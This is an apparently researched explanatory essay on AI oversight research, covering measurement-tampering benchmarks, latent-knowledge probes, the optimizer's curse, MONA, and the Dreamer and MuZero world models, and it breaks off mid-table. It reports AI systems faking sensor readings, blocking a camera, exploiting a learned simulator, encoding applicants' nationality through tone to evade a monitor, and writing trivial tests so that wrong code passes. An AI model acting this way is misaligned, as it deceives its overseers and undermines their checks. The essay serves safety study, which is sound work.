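*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt et al., 2023) turns the vault into a few lines of Python code. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond object. A "protector" and a "robber" each run several commands, and then three measurements are taken: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond, a rock of the same hardness stays behind, and the protector has rewritten the other two measurements so that they always come out positive. All three measurements are therefore positive even though the diamond is gone.

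The researchers used 29 templates for easy commands, which never cause tampering, and 76 for hard ones, which can. A language model with 350 million parameters learned to predict the measurements from the code. Each version of the training data had 5,000 trusted examples, built only from easy commands, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% had three positive measurements and no diamond. Training could not use the true answers for the untrusted examples, which would also be unavailable in a real vault.

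The score was AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Roger and colleagues built three more datasets in the same way.

| Dataset | Measurements | Hidden fact | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness, printed contents | Is the diamond in the list? | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
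| Generated stories | What three audits of an AI's profits would find | Did the AI make the money? | The best method was far from perfect, and some did worse than guessing |
| Text properties | Whether an edited text contains joy, predictions and a film reference | Did a particular editing rule apply? | The best method beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | Whether each test passes | Is the program correct? | No method made much progress |

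The ceiling was a model trained on the true answers. Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about how close the four methods came to it on the diamond data, so the safest conclusion is only that the methods beat the baselines.

The most interesting method trains a probe on examples where the measurements disagree. If the shine is right and the hardness is wrong, someone has probably faked the shine measurement and failed to fake the hardness one, and the probe can learn what tampering looks like inside the model. It worked best on the stories and the edited texts. This is a good reason to have several sensors, even if a clever plan could fool them all, because failed attempts provide examples of tampering. A planner that only tried plans it expected to succeed completely would leave far fewer failures to learn from.

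Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the tampering themselves, and no planner searched for it. Their models were small, and they call the diamond data their least realistic.

### Experiments on "quirky" language models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether a probe trained on easy cases ends up like the direct translator. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the question and to make a systematic mistake when the name is "Bob". For example, when the name is "Bob", a model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 quirky models by training each of eight base models on each of twelve sets of questions.

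They then fitted simple probes using only Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. A probe that had learned what the model will output would match Bob's answers, and one that had learned the truth would match Alice's. Probes trained to give Bob's answers set the floor, with an average AUROC of 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts set the ceiling, at 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, 75% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. When only the name changed and the difficulty stayed the same, it recovered 89% of the gap.

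This is encouraging because the simplest training strategy mostly worked, though its success depended on where the probe was in the network. Probes in the middle layers tended to follow the truth, while those in later layers sometimes copied the model's output instead. Methods that needed no labels rarely did this, but they were less accurate overall, and training them on all the questions instead of the easy ones made them much worse.

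Mallen and colleagues also tried anomaly detection. A detector trained only on Alice's easy questions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95.

That figure was partly an effect of the names. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, pointed out that a detector could do well just by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. They replaced the two names with 16 that behave like Alice and 16 that behave like Bob, and tested the detectors on names they hadn't seen. With a standard detector, the results got worse or stayed about the same on every task except modular addition. The best detectors averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, where they were close to chance on many of the non-arithmetic tasks.

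Those averages come from the setting in which the detector can also study the unlabelled test cases. The vault's owners would have to catch the first theft, and detectors did somewhat worse when they couldn't study the test cases beforehand. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may suit low-stakes uses, but high-stakes ones need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them.

### Models that keep secrets

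More recent work mostly studies language models that hide something they could say. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They could recover the word both by questioning the model and by reading its internal numbers. In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The methods that did best in every setting wrote the beginning of the model's reply and let the model reveal the secret as it continued. These methods didn't use the model's internals.

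This trick works because the models can already put the secret into words. A predictor of camera footage can't do that, so the vault's owners would need something closer to a reporter. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes two methods of that kind, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, which train a separate decoder to interpret a language model's internal numbers. Its own method trains a second persona inside the model, with access to the same latent states. *MechELK* (2026) combines ways of locating, checking and drawing out hidden knowledge, and reports success in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. As with Mallen's probes, a reporter that succeeds on questions with known answers may still go wrong where people can't check, which is the case that matters for the vault.

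### Does the predictor hold the fact at all?

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering to have predicted the footage. But a predictor that always outputs a diamond on a pedestal would be right about the covered camera by luck, and its latent state would contain nothing about a screen. One way to check is to delete the step that puts the screen up and run the predictor again. If it had been tracking the robbery, it should now predict an empty pedestal. Christiano and colleagues use similar criteria for knowledge. They look for a feature of the computation that correlates with the fact and makes the predictions more accurate.

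Even a predictor that represents the screen may not represent where the diamond is. Once the screen is up, the diamond's location doesn't affect any later image, so training on images alone doesn't reward the predictor for tracking it. The reporter could then answer "Is the camera showing the room?" but not "Where is the diamond?" The first answer is enough for an overseer to reject the plan. The convincing fake is a harder case because the camera really is showing the room. If a fake and a real diamond look the same in all the footage that the predictor has to predict, it might never need to represent which one is on the pedestal.

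The fact may also be present in a form that people can't read. The predictor might represent the world as atoms, or in concepts that people don't have, so that "the diamond is in the vault" corresponds to some enormous function of its internal numbers. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. They worry most about cases where the translation is more complicated than the predictor itself, because a reporter could then invent the structure that its evaluators are looking for. They don't claim that AI systems will turn out this way. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

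A more practical objection is that nobody has to build such a vault, because the owners could restrict the search to plans they understand. Christiano and colleagues agree that this would avoid the problem, but they expect that plans nobody understands may work better and that somebody will then use them.

A reporter could be useful even without a worst-case guarantee. Mallen and colleagues note that a method can help even if it is no more accurate than the existing checks, provided that it makes different mistakes. If an overseer misses 10% of tampering plans and a reporter independently misses 20%, only 2% get past both. A human simulator makes the same mistakes as the overseer, so if it were the second check, 10% would still get through.

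## Searching for the plan that people approve

The SmartVault's owners lost their diamond because their system searched for the footage that people would rate best. An overseer who only accepts or rejects a finished plan is much less exposed to this kind of search. Suppose an overseer mistakenly approves one bad plan in a thousand, at random. A single bad plan then has a 0.1% chance of being approved. If the planner can try a thousand bad plans and carry out any that the overseer approves, the chance that at least one is approved is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, even though the overseer is just as careful.

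A planner with a learned model of the overseer's ratings can try those thousand plans on the model without showing the overseer any of them. A planner that can revise and resubmit a rejected plan as often as it needs to is also searching for approval, but more slowly.

### The optimizer's curse

Ratings contain errors, so picking the highest-rated plan favours plans that the rater happens to overrate. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the example of a company that always funds the project with the highest forecast return and so consistently earns less than it forecast.

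Let $V_i$ be the true value of plan $i$ and $R_i=V_i+\varepsilon_i$ its rating, where the error $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero. The rating of any plan chosen in advance is then right on average. For the plan with the top rating,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i R_i\big]\ \ge\ \max_i \mathbb{E}[R_i]=\max_i V_i$$

The left side is the winner's average rating, and the right side is the value of the best plan, which the winner's own value can't exceed. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) applies to decisions based on data. The two sides are equal only if the errors never change which plan wins.

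To see how large the gap can be, take $N$ equally good plans whose ratings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that one error is below $x$, the probability that all of them are is $\Phi(x)^N$. The average of the largest error is therefore

$$m_N=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\;d\big[\Phi(x)^N\big]$$

which is about 1.5 for ten plans, 3.2 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million. ReQueST's planner compared 128 random sequences, which gives about 2.6. All of this is overstatement, since no plan is better than any other.

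Plans usually do differ in value. If true values are also normal, with standard deviation $\sigma_V$, and the errors have standard deviation $\sigma_E$, the part of a rating $r$ that is real is on average

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid R=r]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}\;r$$

with both measured from the average plan. When the two standard deviations are equal, half of any high rating is real.

| Plans compared | Overstatement if all plans are equally good | Winner's rating if plans differ ($\sigma_V=\sigma_E=1$) | Winner's true value |
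| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

With errors like these, a larger search is still worth doing. The winner disappoints by more and more, but it also gets better.

The formula also suggests correcting each rating by multiplying it by the share that is real. If every plan has the same amount of error, this removes the disappointment without changing which plan wins. It can change the winner when some plans are harder to judge than others. For instance, a familiar plan with a rating of 2 and an error of 0.5 keeps 80% of its rating, or 1.6, while an unfamiliar plan with a rating of 3 and an error of 2 keeps 20%, or 0.6. But the overseer has to know how large the errors are. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that such an estimate is trustworthy only if the truth is among the possibilities it includes, and that the calculation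 often takes too much computation.

### When a few ratings are badly wrong

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution. Suppose that, in the example above, one plan in 10,000 also triggers a mistake that adds 20 points to its rating. A planner that compares a thousand plans will probably not find one of these, and the plan it chooses has an average true value of about 2.1. With 10,000 plans, the planner will probably find one and choose it, even if it is otherwise ordinary, and the average falls to about 1.1. With a million, the planner finds about a hundred and always chooses one of them. The average is then 1.8, compared with 3.4 without the mistake.

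*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) tests this by simulation. It draws a true value and an error for each of $N$ options and picks the option with the highest total, running 100 trials at each $N$ from 1 to 65,536. When the error was normal, the winner's true value rose steadily with $N$. When the error came from a Lévy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite, the winner's true value never rose significantly above zero.

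More selection can also produce worse results than choosing at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the Goodhart effect is weak when the error is normal, but that a measure can become negatively correlated with the goal when the error follows a power law. In the worst case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance for good and bad options. This can happen if bad options have errors that are rarer but much larger. Covering the SmartVault's camera fits that description because very few plans do it and it makes a theft look like a night when nothing went wrong.

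One way to limit the damage is to search less hard. A planner could take plans from a source that people trust, such as records of what human operators did, and choose at random from the top-rated 1%. If the average overestimate across all the trusted plans is $c$, the average in the top 1% is at most $100c$, even if all the overestimation is there. The planner gives up the chance of finding anything much better than the operators' best plans.

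### Errors in the world model

Even a perfect rater can approve a bad plan if the prediction is wrong. The score that a planner maximises is

$$\text{score}(p)=V(p)+e_{\text{model}}(p)+e_{\text{rating}}(p)$$

where $e_{\text{model}}$ is how much the prediction flatters plan $p$ and $e_{\text{rating}}$ is the rater's mistake about that prediction. The search favours a high total, so it will exploit either error.

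David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported an example in 2018, using an agent that played a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters in the scene shoot fireballs across a room, and the agent's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. They trained it entirely inside a simulator that a neural network had learned from recordings of random play. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. When a fireball started to form, the agent could sometimes make it disappear by moving in a certain way.

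Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how random the simulator was. With very little randomness, its monsters hardly ever fired. The agent survived an average of 2,086 steps in the simulator but only 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 it would have survived by moving at random. With much more randomness, tricks that depended on a precise flaw in the simulator stopped working reliably, and the agent survived 918 steps in the simulator and 1,092 in the real game.

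Anyone who knew the game would have noticed that the monsters weren't firing. A subtler flaw, such as fireballs that move slightly too slowly, would be harder to see. An overseer also can't rely on the world model's accuracy on ordinary recordings. A model that is wrong about only 1% of random plans could be wrong about most of the winning ones, because its errors may have made them win.

### Approval-directed agents

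In 2014, Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the SmartVault report, proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It doesn't search for a plan to reach a goal. Any foresight comes from the overseer, who rates an action highly if it seems likely to have good results.

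In the SmartVault, an approval-directed agent would have to consider what its overseer thinks of putting a screen in front of the camera, not how they would rate the resulting footage. The overseer would disapprove, as they would of an action that deceived them or kept them from correcting the agent. Christiano hoped that even a rough estimate of the overseer's ratings would rule out such actions.

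The agent also has fewer options to compare. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, it compares ten options at a time, while a planner that scores whole plans chooses among $10^{20}$. This advantage depends on actions being simple. If an action can be a three-paragraph proposal, the number of options is enormous again, and some proposals may persuade the overseer for bad reasons.

An overseer also has to understand the action. The SmartVault's owners couldn't follow some of the actuator commands, so they would have to either reject useful commands along with harmful ones or approve some that they didn't understand. Longer reflection might help, but the agent has to predict what the overseer would conclude, and its predictions may contain errors that favour bad actions.

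### The dispute over optimising an evaluator

In 2022, alignment researchers argued online about whether anyone should build agents that aim for an evaluator's approval. The critics considered a system in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. If the designers want diamonds, for example, the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce, and the actor looks for the plan with the highest grade. Any grader that people could realistically build will give very high grades to some bad plans, so an actor that searches well will find those plans. The critics think this would happen even with a goal as simple as planting flowers.

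To illustrate this, they imagine a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise a boy who cares about working hard, or one who cares about whether she thinks he works hard. The two boys behave the same way when they are young. As the boy who cares about her opinion gets smarter, he notices what influences it. For example, she has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives her son more credit for time spent near the teacher, so he spends more time there and less time working. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such weaknesses.

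The critics object to what the trained agent aims for, not to the use of grades during training. One of them was about 95% confident that an equally intelligent actor could exploit any grader that people would train, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor.

Their opponents replied that agents with their own values face the same pressure, because people have to instil those values and may get them slightly wrong. If trainers mistake a picture of a diamond for a real one and reward the agent, it may learn to value pictures and search for them as hard as any actor searches for grades. The critics answered that an agent that cares about diamonds would try to avoid errors in its own evaluations. But it would have to notice the errors first, and for that it needs another standard to check its evaluations against. The Doom agent learned to exploit its simulator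 without a human grader, so the pressure doesn't depend on having one. The critics are probably right that an agent's aims affect whether it would welcome correction, since an agent that cared about surviving the real game would want to be tested there.

Considering few plans makes an agent safer only if the source of those plans hasn't already been heavily selected for approval. People deciding how to get to the shops may think of two or three options, and under the table's assumptions the overstatement for the best of three equally good plans is only 0.85. But that figure leaves out how the agent came up with the three. The Doom agent didn't compare any plans when it acted, because the selection had happened earlier, when training kept the versions of the agent that scored best in the simulator. Similarly, if a language model suggests three plans after training on a million ratings, the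 ratings have already influenced all three.

Defenders of graders also argued that people can strengthen them. A grader can make some errors as long as the actor can't exploit them. If a plan calls for releasing a certain DNA sequence into a pond, a grader can't judge the plan from the sequence alone, but it may learn what the sequence is for if it also sees the actor's reasoning. Graders could refuse to score plans they don't understand, and developers could improve the grader before pairing it with a more capable actor.

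In the example at the start of this section, if the overseer mistakenly approves one bad plan in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the chance that at least one of a thousand bad plans gets through falls from 63% to 1%. It returns to 63% if the planner tries 100,000 bad plans. Trying more plans mostly takes computing time, while better reviews usually take more of people's time. Refusing to score confusing plans doesn't help with plans that look clear and good, such as the one that covers the vault's camera. Stronger graders are therefore valuable, but they work best with a limit on the search.

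### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit how far ahead the search can look. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a way of training agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come later, so training can discover a harmful plan whose early steps pay off only at the end. MONA gives an action credit only for its immediate reward and for the overseer's forecast of how useful it will be:

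$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\ \big[\,r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the action the agent learns to take in state $s$, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the forecast, which Farquhar and colleagues call non-myopic approval. Later events don't change the reward for the action. If an agent blocks a camera so that it can cheat afterwards, its reward for blocking the camera depends only on what the overseer thinks of that action.

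Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state and reward but not later ones, so it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. They also note that although MONA removes an incentive for multi-step tricks, the agent could still find and use one by accident.

### The Camera Dropbox experiment

In Camera Dropbox, an agent moves around a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera points along the bottom row towards the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step, for up to 50 steps. The designers want it to push in one box, but if it first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both.

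Suppose one box takes 10 steps and the trick takes 25. The intended behaviour earns $1-0.10=0.90$ and the trick earns $2-0.25=1.75$, so an agent that looks far enough ahead will choose the trick.

To simulate the overseer, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best behaviour under the intended reward, which gives 1 point for the first box and −1 for each further one. The forecast for an action was how well this behaviour would do from the resulting position. They added random noise to represent less reliable overseers. They also varied the number of steps over which the agent optimised its reward, from 1 (MONA) to 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning).

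| Overseer's forecast | Optimising over one step | Optimising over more steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | Pushes in one box | Blocks the camera and pushes in both |
| Noisy | Does the task less reliably | Does the task well without cheating at some horizons, but cheats at longer ones |
| None | Fails at the task | Needs a longer horizon to do the task at all |

The agent avoided cheating better with no forecast than with a very noisy one. This suggests that the short horizon prevents cheating, while the forecast mainly makes the agent competent.

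Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a neural network and got the same contrast. When they started training from a network that always cheated, MONA replaced the trick with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn that behaviour from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA does more than keep the agent from stumbling on the trick. In a variant where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, it could optimise over more steps before it started cheating when the trick was more complicated.

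The simulated overseer's forecast came from an agent that could carry out the intended solution, so the experiment shows that MONA works when the overseer has good foresight. It doesn't test whether people have such foresight.

### Predicted outcomes can bring the problem back

In another experiment, a language model summarises a loan application, then decides from that summary alone whether to grant the loan. A monitor penalises the summary for mentioning the applicant's nationality. In the artificial training data, nationality matched the correct decision every time, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model stopped naming the nationality but expressed it through tone, writing more negatively about English applicants than about Welsh ones with the same finances. With MONA, the model came close to the best performance possible without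 using nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues then changed the approval score. They had a fixed language model decide on the loan from the summary, and used the result to score the summary. This kept the agent from coordinating with its own later decisions, but the agent still learned to influence the fixed model through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again.

Farquhar and colleagues note that if an overseer approves actions by simulating what the agent would do next and rating the result, a perfect simulator creates much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. People can still use accurate predictions to reject a bad plan, but if training rewards the agent for how its predicted outcome looks, the agent can learn to produce outcomes that look good. To keep MONA's protection, overseers have to base their approval on why the action itself seems useful.

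Reading the text doesn't necessarily help either. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality and kept expressing it through tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before the experiment.

### What MONA costs

MONA almost always earns less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it gives up plans whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not learn such a move, because the overseer wouldn't have approved of it.

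How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer's forecast. If the forecast is ideal, MONA finds the best possible behaviour. If the forecast is the result an expert would be expected to get from each position, MONA does at least as well as the expert, so it can do better than imitating the expert.

A model that earns less measured reward can still do better work. In one programming task, a language model wrote tests and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times, followed by wrong code that passed. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate tests that it hadn't written. MONA wouldn't stop the model from cheating within a single step, for example by hard-coding the expected answers in its program, so developers have to keep each step small enough to judge.

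Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose tricks people could probably still detect and fix.

### A follow-up with a learned overseer

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal forecast with one learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it would lead to cheating. The agent's reward was the first probability minus the second.

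| Training | Cheats | Behaves as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with an ideal forecast | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned forecast | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the figures for ordinary reinforcement learning and the ideal forecast from data the original team released, instead of retraining those agents. The agent with the learned forecast trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run.

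The lack of cheating in the learned case is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything also fails to cheat. As Heath notes, the forecast may have been too poor to teach the agent anything. Longer training could make the agent competent, but it would also give the agent more chances to find errors in the classifiers.

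## Dreamer and MuZero: models with and without a picture decoder

ReQueST's contractors could judge behaviour in advance because the world model produced video for them to watch. Many agents that learn a world model don't need video to act, and some never produce any. Dreamer, a series of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, trains its world model partly by having it reconstruct camera images, and then trains a policy on the model's predictions. Dreamer can show an overseer pictures of what it predicts, but it doesn't use them to choose actions. MuZero, from DeepMind, trains its model only to predict rewards, values and good moves. It searches through those predictions before each action, but doesn't produce pictures of them that an overseer could inspect.

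### How Dreamer learns

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer. Its world model is a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. In the latent state $s_t=(h_t,z_t)$, $h_t$ summarises everything up to the latest action, and $z_t$ holds what the current image adds. An encoder computes $z_t$ from the image and $h_t$. A dynamics predictor guesses $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, and rollouts use this guess because they have no image to encode.

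From $s_t$, other networks predict the reward $r_t$, whether the episode continues ($c_t$), and the image $o_t$ itself. The loss for one step is

$$-\ln p(o_t\mid s_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid s_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid s_t)\;+\;(1+0.1)\,\max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\,]\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly the predictor's prediction $p$ fits the encoder's output $q$. It appears twice, with weight 1 to improve the predictor and with weight 0.1 to make the encoder's output easier to predict.

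The policy, which Hafner and colleagues call the actor, learns entirely inside the model. Each rollout starts from the latent state of a recorded moment. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state and reward, and this repeats for 16 steps. A second network, the critic, estimates later rewards. The actor becomes more likely to choose actions that lead to a higher total reward than the critic estimated. With the same settings on more than 150 tasks, Dreamer beat specialised algorithms on many of them. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a hand-made sequence of easier tasks.

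### What the reconstruction loss guarantees

*MuDreamer* (2024), a variant that drops the reconstruction loss, describes that loss as making all information about the observations pass through the model's hidden state. If this worked perfectly, an overseer could trust the decoder to show what the camera would see. But the loss measures average pixel error, so some mistakes increase it much less than others.

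Suppose a greyscale image has 100 by 100 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and the error is the sum of squared differences. Leaving out a white ball of four pixels on a black background adds 4 to the error. Getting the background's brightness wrong by 0.03 adds about 9. A model with limited capacity therefore reduces its error more by getting the background right than by drawing the ball.

The decoder also learns only from latent states that the encoder computed with access to a real image, but in a rollout it decodes the predictor's guesses. The KL term trains the encoder and predictor to agree, but the $\max(1,\cdot)$ means it has no training effect once the divergence falls below 1. If the encoder were almost certain that a door is locked, the KL term would not penalize a predictor that put the chance at 37%, since $-\ln 0.37\approx 1$, provided that the rest of its guess was right.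 About 63% of the rollouts sampled from there would show the door unlocked. Hafner and colleagues chose this allowance so that the model doesn't make its states easy to predict by removing information from them, and their decoded predictions look good over 45 frames. Even so, a clear reconstruction of the present is weaker evidence about the rollout than it seems.

### Rollouts that train the policy but don't choose the action

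Dreamer samples its actions from the actor "without lookahead planning", as Hafner and colleagues put it. The agent still needs the encoder and the running summary $h_t$ to act, but a developer could delete the decoder and the dynamics predictor after training without changing the agent's behavior. The actor doesn't need the pictures during training either. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains that Dreamer's policy learns from sequences of latent states, not from pixels.

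Someone could still run the world model separately to show an overseer what the actor is likely to do, as with any policy that acts without planning. But the actor samples its actions from a probability distribution. If it gives "left" a 60% chance and "right" 40%, the previewed first move matches the robot's only 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$), unless the developers make the robot carry out the previewed action.

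Rejecting a preview is also harder than rejecting a plan. A planner that has scored a hundred plans can move to the next one, but the actor has no list of alternatives, so the system can only sample again, stop, or hand control to a person.

The preview may be too short to show why an action is worthwhile. A Minecraft episode lasts up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes, so Dreamer's 16-step training rollouts cover less than a second of play. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. The critic summarizes everything beyond the 16 steps for the actor as a single number, with no picture.

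The training rollouts are more useful for explaining why the policy has a certain habit, because the policy learned from them. Someone who decoded a sample of them could catch an actor exploiting a flaw in the model, like the Doom agent that kept simulated monsters from firing. But this would be an audit of the training, and it would have to happen before the agent starts work.

### Dreamer without the decoder

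Hafner and colleagues tested which parts of the loss matter by stopping either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value predictions from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction loss. Several 2026 variants suggest that reconstructing pictures isn't necessary, as long as something else makes the latent state informative.

The difficulty is collapse. If the only goal is for latent states to be predictable, the encoder can give every image the same numbers, which are perfectly predictable and useless. Reconstruction prevents this. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, prevent it in another way. Their encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and a small added network tries to produce a matching list from the latent state. Over a batch of examples, they compute the correlation $C_{ij}$ between the $i$-th number of one list and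 the $j$-th of the other, and minimise

$$\sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2+\alpha\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum makes matching numbers agree, and the second, with weight $\alpha$, keeps different numbers from carrying the same information. A collapsed encoder scores badly because numbers that never vary can't correlate with anything.

Their agent trained 1.59 times as fast as DreamerV3 and performed about as well on 20 standard control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks. It performed substantially better on a new set of tasks with tiny relevant objects, such as a target at a third of its usual size. This fits their argument that reconstruction uses capacity on backgrounds. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) trains a model to predict the encoder's summary of the next image. It reports better results on navigation tasks that need long memory and equally good results on standard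 control. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) matches the original Dreamer on Crafter, a simplified 2D relative of Minecraft, and suggests that removing the decoder should reduce computation.

Removing the picture decoder can make a model safer if its latent state then tracks a small object it would otherwise omit, even if nobody can see the object on a screen. But the loss no longer requires the state to contain enough to redraw the scene. The state only has to match the encoder's own summary, and nobody has specified what that summary should include. Developers have no particular reason to keep the decoder, since training is faster without it. They can fit one to the finished model later, but it can show only what the model has kept.

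### MuZero's three networks

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built an agent that plans with a learned model before every move. Its representation network $h$ turns past observations into a latent state. Its dynamics network $g$ takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state and a reward. Its prediction network $f$ takes a latent state and outputs a policy (a probability for each move) and a value (the expected future reward).

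MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows promising moves down a tree of predicted states until it reaches an untried move, then adds the state that $g$ predicts for that move. It uses the new state's estimated value to update the average value of every state along the way. MuZero then picks its move according to how often the simulations tried each one. It ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

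For training, Schrittwieser and colleagues take a recorded game, start from a real position, and unroll the model for $K=5$ steps along the moves that the agent actually made. The loss is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k},r^k)+\ell^v(G_{t+k},v^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},p^k)\Big]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $r^k$, $v^k$ and $p^k$ are the model's reward, value and policy after $k$ steps. The targets are the observed reward $u$, the outcome or later score $G$, and the move probabilities $\pi$ that the search produced. The last term keeps the network's weights small.

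No term in MuZero's training loss requires the model to reconstruct the observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that the latent state needn't contain enough information to do so, nor match the true state of the environment. They consider this an advantage, since the model has much less to learn. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at chess, shogi and Go. It also beat R2D2, the baseline from the ReQueST experiments, on 42 of 57 Atari games.

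### Value equivalence

The theory behind this choice is the value-equivalence principle. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, define it with the Bellman operator, which computes the value of following a policy $\pi$ for one step and then collecting $v$:

$$\mathcal T_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb E\big[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\big]$$

Here $A$ is the action that $\pi$ picks in state $s$, $S'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. A model, with its own operator $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$, is value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$ if

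$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v=\mathcal T_\pi v\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and }v\in\mathcal V$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, only a perfect model qualifies. Proper value equivalence requires only that every policy in $\Pi$ have the same long-run value in the model as in the real environment, $\tilde v_\pi=v_\pi$. Many models can satisfy this, and Grimm and colleagues prove that if $\Pi$ contains all policies, a policy that is optimal in any of these models is also optimal in the real environment. They also show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence.

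Another result from Grimm and colleagues matters more for inspection. If the state consists of two parts, $x$ and $y$, and no policy's value depends on $y$, then a properly value-equivalent model can predict anything about $y$. They have image backgrounds in mind, but $y$ could be anything the designers left out of the reward.

### Two routes and a vase

Suppose the delivery robot from the first section can reach a room in three steps, either through the hall or through a side room. The step cost and delivery reward are the same as before. The hall has a vase on a narrow stand, and the robot always knocks it over when it goes that way. The reward does not include the vase.

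| After step | Reward, either route | Value still to come | Best next move | Vase, hall route | Vase, side route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | 8 | Forward | Broken | Intact |
| 2 | −1 | 9 | Forward | Broken | Intact |
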